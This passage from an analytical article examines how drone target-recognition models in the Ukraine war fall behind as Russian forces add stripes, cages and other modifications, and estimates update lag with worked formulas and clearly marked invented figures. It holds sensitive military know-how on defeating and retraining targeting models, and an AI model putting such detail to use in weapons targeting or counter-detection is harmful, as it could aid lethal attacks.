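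RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might mean the pattern was already evolving, but photographs of both patterns were published within about three days of each other, leaving hardly any time for Ukraine to retrain a model and Russia to notice. Two workshops may simply have painted their trucks differently.

*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana, quotes one Russian military blogger who called the stripes an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones and cites another who named the Hornet. *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), on the Russian site www1.ru, gives the same explanation. Neither article quotes an official or anyone from a unit that painted a truck. The bloggers may have inferred the purpose from how the stripes look and when they appeared, as Western experts did.

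Geert De Cubber, the Belgian specialist who discussed military buses, told RFE/RL that a detector would perform worse if its training pictures contained no stripes like these. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint makes the trucks unlike those in the model's training data.

The effect of the stripes probably also depends on distance. If they are 30 centimetres wide, each is less than two pixels wide at one kilometre in the earlier example of a drone camera, so black and white partly blur into grey. At 500 metres, the longest range at which the Hornet reportedly locks on, each stripe is a little over three pixels wide. The picture then contains strong edges that cross the cab and cargo bed without following the outline of either. A model that recognises trucks by the line between cab and bed could miss the truck.

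The stripes resemble the "dazzle" patterns that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917, but their use on ships is little guide to whether they work on trucks. Submarine crews had to aim torpedoes at where a ship would be, and dazzle was meant to make them misjudge its speed and heading. A drone can correct its course all the way to its target, so stripes on a truck have to prevent recognition or tracking instead.

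### Reasons to doubt the paint

Branka Marijan, a researcher at Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, told France 24 that a truck's black and white stripes would offer very little protection from a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. In sunshine, black stripes warm up more than white ones, so a thermal camera could pick up a faint pattern, but the hot engine would remain visible. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said the result would depend partly on how a drone combines its thermal and visible-light cameras, and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature.

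People are a bigger problem, because a striped truck on a brown road is much easier to see than a green one. Newdick argues that the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to look at the truck, even through a camera. In an invented example, a passing drone finds a plain green truck 50 per cent of the time, whether a model or a person does the searching. Stripes lower the model's rate to 30 per cent and raise the person's to 70. If models do 80 per cent of the searching, drones find the striped truck 38 per cent of the time, so the paint helps. If models do only 20 per cent, drones find it 62 per cent of the time, so the paint puts the crew at greater risk.

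With a Hornet, both the model and the operator look for targets. If the model fails to flag the truck, the operator may still notice the stripes. Once the operator has selected the truck, the paint could help the drone follow it, because a basic tracker follows a high-contrast patch more easily than a dull green one.

Ukraine can also retrain its models. Humphreys told RFE/RL that this would take thousands of images of vehicles with dazzle paint. Russia could then change the pattern, he said, and Ukraine would have to retrain again. That number of images may be too high. Edited pictures helped in the Dutch experiments, and stripes should be far easier to imitate than nets or fitted covers. A developer could draw thousands of random stripes and swirls on existing photographs of trucks without waiting for Russia to paint real ones.

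What the model learns from such pictures depends on which trucks carry the paint. If the random patterns appear on trucks of every kind, military and civilian, the model learns to ignore paint. That should also help with patterns Russia has not tried yet, but, as with the buses, the model could no longer use paint to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. If the stripes appear only on military trucks, the model learns to treat them as evidence of military use. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. On a road that civilians share, the stripes would then mark a truck as military, much as a cage does a car.

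Training a model to look for stripes also has risks. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design printed on a building. Russian crews could paint stripes on wrecks to attract drones. Looking for stripes would also stop helping as soon as Russia changed the paint.

### What happened to the striped trucks

No one has published a test of the stripes against a drone's recognition model. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) reports the nearest equivalent, by the pro-war Russian Telegram channel Two Majors. The channel tested the AI services Perplexity, Gemini and Grok on a striped truck. All three recognised both the truck and the camouflage, and the channel mocked the paint as ineffective.

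The result shows that the truck is recognisable, as any human reader of the channel could see, but not that a Hornet would recognise it. The chatbots run on large computers and were trained on enormous collections of general pictures, which probably include zebras and dazzle ships. A drone has a small processor, and its moving camera captures the truck at a few dozen pixels long.

Ukrainian statements are no more specific. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not stop his unit from burning the trucks, according to United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). Kolesnyk gave no figures and had an obvious reason to sound confident. A spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russia kept testing new camouflage and Ukraine kept adapting, but would not give details. This suggests that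 developers took such changes seriously, but it doesn't show whether stripes had caused any misses.

Overall truck losses don't show whether the paint works either. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is losing so many trucks it’s now eyeing Cold War scrap* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted nearly 7,000 Russian trucks destroyed in May. For July, Euromaidan Press' *28 tanks in single day* (2026) gives a Ukrainian count of nearly 14,000 trucks and other transport vehicles. The rise doesn't show that the paint failed, because Ukraine was flying large numbers of Hornets that summer and most Russian trucks may never have had stripes. If one truck in 100 had them and they halved its chance of destruction, a monthly total of 7,000 would fall by only 35. It would be more useful to compare the loss rates of striped and plain trucks on the same roads.

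Coverage of the stripes declined after June. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, 2026) reports that Humphreys discussed them again in The Economist in July. He said an AI system might not recognise a striped truck because its training data were unlikely to include one. This repeated the June argument and added no new evidence from the front. It is unclear whether Russia painted more trucks, switched to other patterns or gave up. Journalists may also have lost interest once the stripes were no longer new.

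### Deliberate and undirected change compared

The tyres and stripes differ from the earlier cases in several ways that matter to a developer. The effects of retraining listed in the table are predictions based on the likely motives, and no one has observed them.

| | Tyres on aircraft | Stripes on trucks | Cages and shells | Vans and motorcycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Probably missile seekers | Probably recognition models on drones | Attacking drones and missiles | Moving troops and supplies |
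| Once models are retrained | Little reason to stay, unless they also protect | A reason to repaint | Crews keep them | Units keep them |
| Variety | One kind of object in many arrangements | Almost unlimited | Wide, with no common design | Limited to vehicles that units can get |
| Other use | Possibly some physical protection | None known | Stopping or weakening attacks | Transport |

Changes that aren't meant to mislead a model may be easier for it to learn, because they last, but also more widespread, because they are useful to crews whether or not the enemy uses a model. Cages fit this pattern, since crews keep them for as long as drones attack and both armies use them widely.

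The tyres don't fit so well with the idea that camouflage and software change quickly in response to each other. Moore described the tyres' effect in public in September 2024. They were still drawing attention in June 2025, when Ukrainian drones attacked Russian bomber bases, almost two years after the first satellite images of them. If the tyres were meant to defeat software, Russia kept the same trick for far longer than a quick contest would suggest.

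Russia may not know whether the tyres work. A missile that hits a bomber leaves no record of whether its seeker recognised the aircraft or the missile just flew to stored coordinates. A truck driver who gets home safely can't tell whether a drone failed to recognise the truck or never flew over it. With so little feedback, an army may keep a useless countermeasure because it is cheap, or drop a useful one after a few unlucky losses. Developers therefore can't assume that the enemy will stop using a deliberate pattern soon after they retrain the model.

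A change that lasts longer isn't always easier for a model to learn. Time helps only by supplying more pictures, and the model first needs pictures that show what distinguishes the target. Armies use vans year after year, but more pictures won't help where military vans look like civilian ones. Stripes may last only weeks, but they are plainly visible and easy to draw.

The second half of the idea, that useful changes spread further, has better support but also exceptions. Paint is cheaper than a welded cage, yet the published photographs of stripes show only a few trucks. This could be because paint helps only in narrow conditions, but cages have also had almost five more years to spread. Turtle tanks stayed rare even though their shells were useful, probably because a shell also hampers the crew. Tyres spread to several types of aircraft, but ground crews have to remove them before every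 flight, which is feasible for a parked bomber but not sensible for a truck in daily use.

The two kinds of change can occur on the same vehicle. Moore's list of things that disrupt a model included tarpaulins and new types of vehicle, which an army may adopt for reasons unrelated to AI. A crew that needs a tarpaulin anyway can choose one with a print that confuses the model and swap it when the print stops working. Retraining the model would give the crew a reason to change the print but not to remove the tarpaulin, so tarpaulins would stay common while their prints could change quickly.

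## How long a model lasts between updates

Schuyler Moore's remark about the tyres implies that a model can be out of date a day after a six-month retraining ends. The weaker claim that recognition models go out of date within months is plausible, given how much vehicles and tactics have changed. Testing it would require measuring one fielded model's performance repeatedly as enemy equipment changed. A search found no published measurements of this kind, though armies may keep such records secret.

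### How to measure a model's ageing

Most published accuracy figures are single measurements. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gives a detection rate of 70 per cent but no earlier or later figure, so the software could be improving or getting worse.

Researchers have also tested other kinds of software over time. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) divides Ukrainian court decisions into three periods: 2008–2013, 2014–2021 and 2022–2026. The researchers trained language models on each period and tested every model on all three. Models lost accuracy on periods later than their own as the material changed, and this loss was larger than the effect of choosing a different model. Training a general model on the three periods in order raised its score on the latest one by 16.5 to 19 percentage points, without losing what it had learned from the oldest.

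The design used with court decisions would also work on drone video to show how quickly a tank detector ages. A developer could train one model on footage from spring 2023, another on spring 2024 and a third on spring 2025, then test each model on footage from all three years. Using the same season and type of drone would leave changes in the enemy as the main difference. The Avengers team could probably run this test already, because its labels record season and resolution.

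A model whose internal numbers stay fixed goes out of date because the enemy's vehicles change, not because it is used. A copy in a warehouse therefore goes out of date as fast as one that flies every day. The term "drift" can mislead readers about this. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes it as a tendency of algorithms to become less accurate with use.

### Documented update times

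There is no direct record of how long a model lasts between updates, so the best evidence is how often developers update their models. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain on new data from the front, but the only timeframe it gives is the week Zvook takes to collect new engine sounds.

Release dates are of little help in judging how long a model lasts. Militarnyi's *Tracks and EW* (2026) describes a major update from Farsight Vision, a Ukrainian-Estonian company whose software searches aerial images. The previous model mainly found heavy and medium-sized equipment, while the new one finds more than 30 types of object, including wheel tracks, wires and antennas. Militarnyi doesn't give the previous model's release date, so the interval is unknown. Even a known interval would be weak evidence, because the company presented the update as an extension to new kinds of object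 rather than a fix for the old model.

Reports on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone video, give two very different update intervals. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven Smart System, which displays possible targets on a map. Each cycle of development, testing, feedback and production took 90 days and matched the corps's schedule of exercises. The cycle covered the whole system, including the software for approving strikes, so it doesn't show how often developers retrained any one recognition model. In early 2022, according to Bateman and Manson, staff supporting Ukraine called Microsoft and Amazon to demand better algorithms, and the algorithms were retrained overnight.

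The most detailed official figures are for mine recognition. Since 2022, the US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) has worked on models that recognise mines in sonar and camera images from unmanned underwater vehicles. Previously, the Navy could update this software only when the vehicles came in for maintenance. *Mean time to effect* (2026), by Domino, which supplies the project's main software platform, says the team separated software updates from vehicle maintenance. It says this cut retraining from 12 months to 6 days and installation on the vehicles from 6 months to 6 days. If installation follows retraining, the total fell from 18 months to 12 days.

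Other accounts give a shorter original update time. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, showed a 97 per cent reduction in the time needed to update a model, from six months to a few days, at an exercise in autumn 2023. Reuters' *US Navy awards $100m contract for AI-assisted minesweeping system* also puts the old update time at up to six months. A cut from six months to six days is about 97 per cent, so the Navy's figure may be the same measurement that Domino gives for installation alone.

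| System | Published time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, early 2022 | Overnight | Retraining for Ukraine |
| Zvook | About a week | Collecting recordings |
| AMMO, according to the Navy | A few days, down from six months | Updating a model |
| AMMO, according to Domino | 6 days, down from 12 months | Retraining |
| AMMO, according to Domino | 6 days, down from 6 months | Installing on vehicles |
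| Maven Smart System | 90 days | Developing and testing the whole system |

These accounts give little detail about when the update period begins. A Navy officer quoted by Domino says that at the 2023 exercise the team collected sensor data, trained new models and returned them to the operators. But the organisers of an exercise presumably know which objects are new and where they lie, whereas in a war someone has to find that out. Another officer, quoted by Verdict, says the project improved the Navy's ability to detect targets, but none of these accounts gives the retrained models' accuracy.

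The Navy has continued to fund the work. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports an award that extended the work beyond mines, and a contract worth up to $99.7 million followed in 2026. Domino's chief operating officer told Reuters that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. This was an example of what the software could do, not an account of an operation. Mines are also an easier case than tanks in one respect, because although an enemy can lay new types, its crews can't modify mines already on the seabed the way they can weld cages on to tanks.

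### From the first sighting to the new software

Update lag is the time between when a change first appears and when a model retrained for it reaches the field. In that time, people have to notice the change, collect and label images, then train, test and install the model. Training is often one of the quickest steps.

It is hard to notice that a model has gone out of date because a vehicle it misses leaves no box on the screen. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps saw an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Monitoring software can also help. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines three open-source monitoring tools and measures how long each takes to reach a decision and whether the decision is right. Computing time matters on a drone with a small processor,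 but it is unlikely to explain a lag of several weeks. The larger difficulty is that a tool comparing recent images with old ones needs enough altered vehicles to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. If one vehicle in 200 has a new shell, the overall mix of images barely changes.

Collecting images can take much longer. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book about the programme. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the Ukraine conflict. But older footage won't show a modification that first appeared last week.

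Collecting pictures of 100 different vehicles with the same modification takes ten days if drones film ten of them a day, but almost two years if drones film one a week. By then, crews may have changed the design. Edited pictures can shorten the wait, since the Dutch team improved its image editor with only 14 real photographs. Developers also have to receive the footage. When Maven's team tried to build a model for finding submarines, it discovered that the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission.

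Extra annotators can speed up labelling. At 30 seconds an image, 10,000 images take about 83 hours, so ten annotators could finish in little more than a working day. Labelling takes longer when annotators can't agree on what an image shows. Experienced observers disagreed about whether the Scorpion was a tank or a light tracked carrier, and more annotators wouldn't have settled the question.

Testing, like collecting, takes longer when the altered vehicles are rare. If a retrained model finds 12 of 20 altered vehicles, its measured recall is 60 per cent, but its true recall could plausibly be between 39 and 78 per cent. If it finds 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53 and 67 per cent. The developer needs enough altered vehicles for this test as well as for training, and must also check that the new model still recognises ordinary vehicles.

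How long a new model takes to install depends on the machine. Zvook's team can update every station remotely, but putting models on drones has been harder. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that Maven had big problems getting its algorithms on to drones made by commercial companies, which thought their own software was good enough. Bateman and Manson add that the algorithms never arrived on time. CSIS reports that fitting the ZIR targeting module to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month. Later software updates should be quicker because the hardware is already in place. But if a unit has a month's supply of attack drones and nobody updates their software, some will still fly with the old model a month after the new one is ready.

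The following invented timings show how these delays add up for a common kind of netting and a rare shell.

| Step | Common netting | Rare shell |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 days | 21 days |
| Collecting | 4 days | 60 days |
| Labelling | 2 days | 2 days |
| Training | 1 day | 1 day |
| Testing | 2 days | 14 days |
| Installing | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total | 14 days | 100 days |

Faster computers that made training instant would shorten the lag for the shell by only 1 per cent, but a better way to report unfamiliar vehicles could save weeks.

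### Two simple formulas

How much an outdated model misses depends on how common the change is. Suppose a share *p* of enemy vehicles carries a modification, and the model finds a share *r*₀ of ordinary vehicles and *r*₁ of modified ones. Then

recall = (1 − *p*)*r*₀ + *p r*₁.

If the model finds 90 per cent of ordinary vehicles and 60 per cent of modified ones, and half of all vehicles carry the modification, overall recall is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. If only 5 per cent carry it, overall recall is 0.885, close to the 0.9 for ordinary vehicles.

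The formula can also be used to estimate how long a model lasts. If a unit needs recall of at least 0.85, the model falls below that level once a sixth of the vehicles carry the modification. That takes about seven weeks if the modification spreads by ten percentage points a month, and more than eight months at two points a month. If the modification never spreads beyond 5 per cent of vehicles, recall stays above 0.85. "Within months" is therefore a reasonable estimate for changes that spread quickly and hide a lot, but not for every change that attracts attention on video.

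Retraining can lower overall recall while a modification is rare. Suppose an update raises recall on modified vehicles from 0.6 to 0.8 but lowers it on ordinary ones from 0.9 to 0.88. If half the vehicles carry the modification, overall recall rises from 0.75 to 0.84. If 5 per cent carry it, overall recall falls from 0.885 to 0.876. The update raises overall recall only when more than about 9 per cent of vehicles carry the modification. Below that share, it may still be worthwhile if the modified vehicles matter more than the others, as turtle tanks leading an assault might.

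The second formula concerns time. If a change comes every *T* days and the update lag is *L* days,

share of time behind = *L*/*T* when *L* is less than *T*, and 1 otherwise.

If the enemy changes its equipment or tactics every 60 days and each model update comes 14 days after the change, the model is out of date about 23 per cent of the time. If updates take more than 60 days, the model is always out of date, because the enemy changes again before the update for the previous change arrives.

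Real changes come at irregular intervals. Three kinds of tank shell appeared within 27 days in spring 2024, and the next form with a known date came 15 weeks later. If changes arrive at random, once every *T* days on average, a model with an update lag of *L* days is up to date only when no change has arrived in the last *L* days. The share of time it is out of date is then 1 − *e*^(−*L*/*T*). If *T* is 60 days, that share is 21 per cent for a lag of 14 days and 81 per cent for a lag of 100, so even a slow developer sometimes catches up during a quiet spell.

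Being out of date also matters less at first than the second formula suggests, because crews don't all modify their vehicles on the same day. If a modification spreads steadily from no vehicles to half of them over 60 days, only about 12 per cent have it after two weeks. Without an update, a model with the recall figures above would find 86.5 per cent of all vehicles at that point and 75 per cent on day 60.

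Neither formula includes false alarms, which a rushed update can increase. Both also treat each modification as separate, although a tank may carry a cage, a net and a jammer at once. Both assume that an update fixes the problem completely. The recall figures vary with distance, viewing angle and weather.

### Snow, jungle and changes made by the enemy

A model can do much worse from one month to the next without any change in the enemy's equipment or tactics. York (2024), in *NYT*, cites Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. Maven's figure fell to 30 per cent in snow, which turns the background white and covers part of the vehicle.

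Those figures describe Maven as it was by early 2024. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports dramatic improvement in the whole targeting system since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but there is no newer figure for how accurately it recognises tanks or how well it performs in snow. American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. That number shows how much they relied on the system, but it doesn't measure how often the system recognised vehicles correctly.

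Terrain can have a similar effect. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

Bateman and Manson say that in February 2022 Maven's algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. Developers retrained them on the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, which quickly supplied many examples, though mostly of vehicles on roads. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that by May, after some early technical difficulties, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine.

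The algorithms also had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, a change in appearance that Russia hadn't chosen. Long after its deployment, the system still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre assessed. These errors may have had little to do with ageing, since Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were also wrong.

To separate the effects of weather from those of enemy modifications, a developer needs to compare the same kinds of vehicle in the same season. These recall figures are invented.

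| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Bare tanks | 90% | 60% |
| Caged tanks | 75% | 45% |

If most tanks have no cages in July but have them by January, the model's recall will fall by up to 45 percentage points. Cages account for only 15 of those points, so collecting summer pictures of caged tanks would leave most of the drop in place. The effects of cages and winter may not simply add together, because snow can settle on a cage and make it look solid.

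The distinction also affects how long an update stays useful. Snow comes back every year, so pictures from one winter help with the next, but an enemy may never return to last year's cage design. Some problems need no retraining. Manson told Hendrix that ocean spray on a drone boat's lens sometimes interrupted an algorithm's tracking of a ship, and a cleaner lens would help more than new pictures of ships.

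### Small models, large models and the remaining gap

Ukrainian developers favour small models that they can retrain often. CSIS explains that these models need less data and run on cheap chips, so developers can update them quickly as the battlefield changes. But model size mainly affects training and the computing power needed on the drone. Before developers can retrain even a small model to recognise a new shell, someone must notice the shell and film enough examples. Project AMMO shows that an organisation can also cut its update time from months to days by changing how it delivers software.

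Having many specialised models also means more testing. Maven had more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22, and its team narrowed them to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. *Point, click, destroy* doesn't explain why. If each model took one person a day to test after an enemy change, 1,500 models would take 1,500 working days and two dozen would take 24.

A large model trained on a wide range of pictures should need less retraining because it has seen more shapes, backgrounds and partly hidden objects. In tests by Liezenga and colleagues, detectors with more parameters generally did better. Three families of detector stood out, and two of them had been trained on larger picture collections than the rest, so size and training data may both have helped. Even the best model did poorly on the military footage, which was not public and so could not have been in any model's training data.

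That test can't show whether large models age more slowly, because it included no modified vehicles. The detectors were also fairly small, since the researchers wanted models that could work in real time and left out the larger versions of one family because of the computing power they required. In the more relevant Dutch camouflage experiment, GroundingDINO lost 30 points on camouflaged vehicles despite its broad general training, though a similar model with more military training might lose less.

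Liezenga and colleagues found that bigger detectors did better when they compared different sizes on the same footage. CSIS's finding that small specialised models were more accurate on drone video comes from a different comparison, in which the Avengers team tested models trained for one source of footage against a single model meant for all sources. A large model trained for one type of drone could therefore have both advantages, if the drone can carry a powerful enough processor.

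The two approaches reduce different parts of the loss. Fast updates reduce *L*, while a model that copes better with unfamiliar vehicles has a higher *r*₁. When the lag is shorter than the time between changes, the average loss of recall is roughly

*p*(*r*₀ − *r*₁) × *L*/*T*.

With the figures used above, a 14-day lag and a change every 60 days that immediately affects half of all vehicles, a small model's average loss is 0.5 × 0.3 × 14/60, or 3.5 percentage points. A large model that takes 60 days to update is always one change behind. Its average loss would be 5 points if it found 80 per cent of modified vehicles before retraining, but 2.5 points, less than the small model's, if it found 85 per cent. Nobody has published the recall of either kind of model on cages or shells that it had never seen, so the choice between them is largely guesswork.

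An army can also use a large model on a server together with a small one on the drone. The large model could draw the first boxes on new footage for people to correct, as GroundingDINO did for the Dutch team's edited pictures, and the small model could then train on the results. This would shorten labelling but not the wait for the first pictures.

Neither approach probably removes the gap after a new change, because nobody can train a model on pictures that don't exist yet, and image editing helps only if someone predicts the change. The gap may be harmless if the change is as small as a jammer on a tank's roof.

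When the gap between updates does matter, people can adapt before the model is updated. Several operators can watch the same stream in Vezha, log what they see and attach screenshots. A screenshot of a tank that the model failed to flag could reach other crews the same day, weeks before a retrained model does. This helps a pilot who chooses targets on a screen, but not a drone that searches for them on its own.
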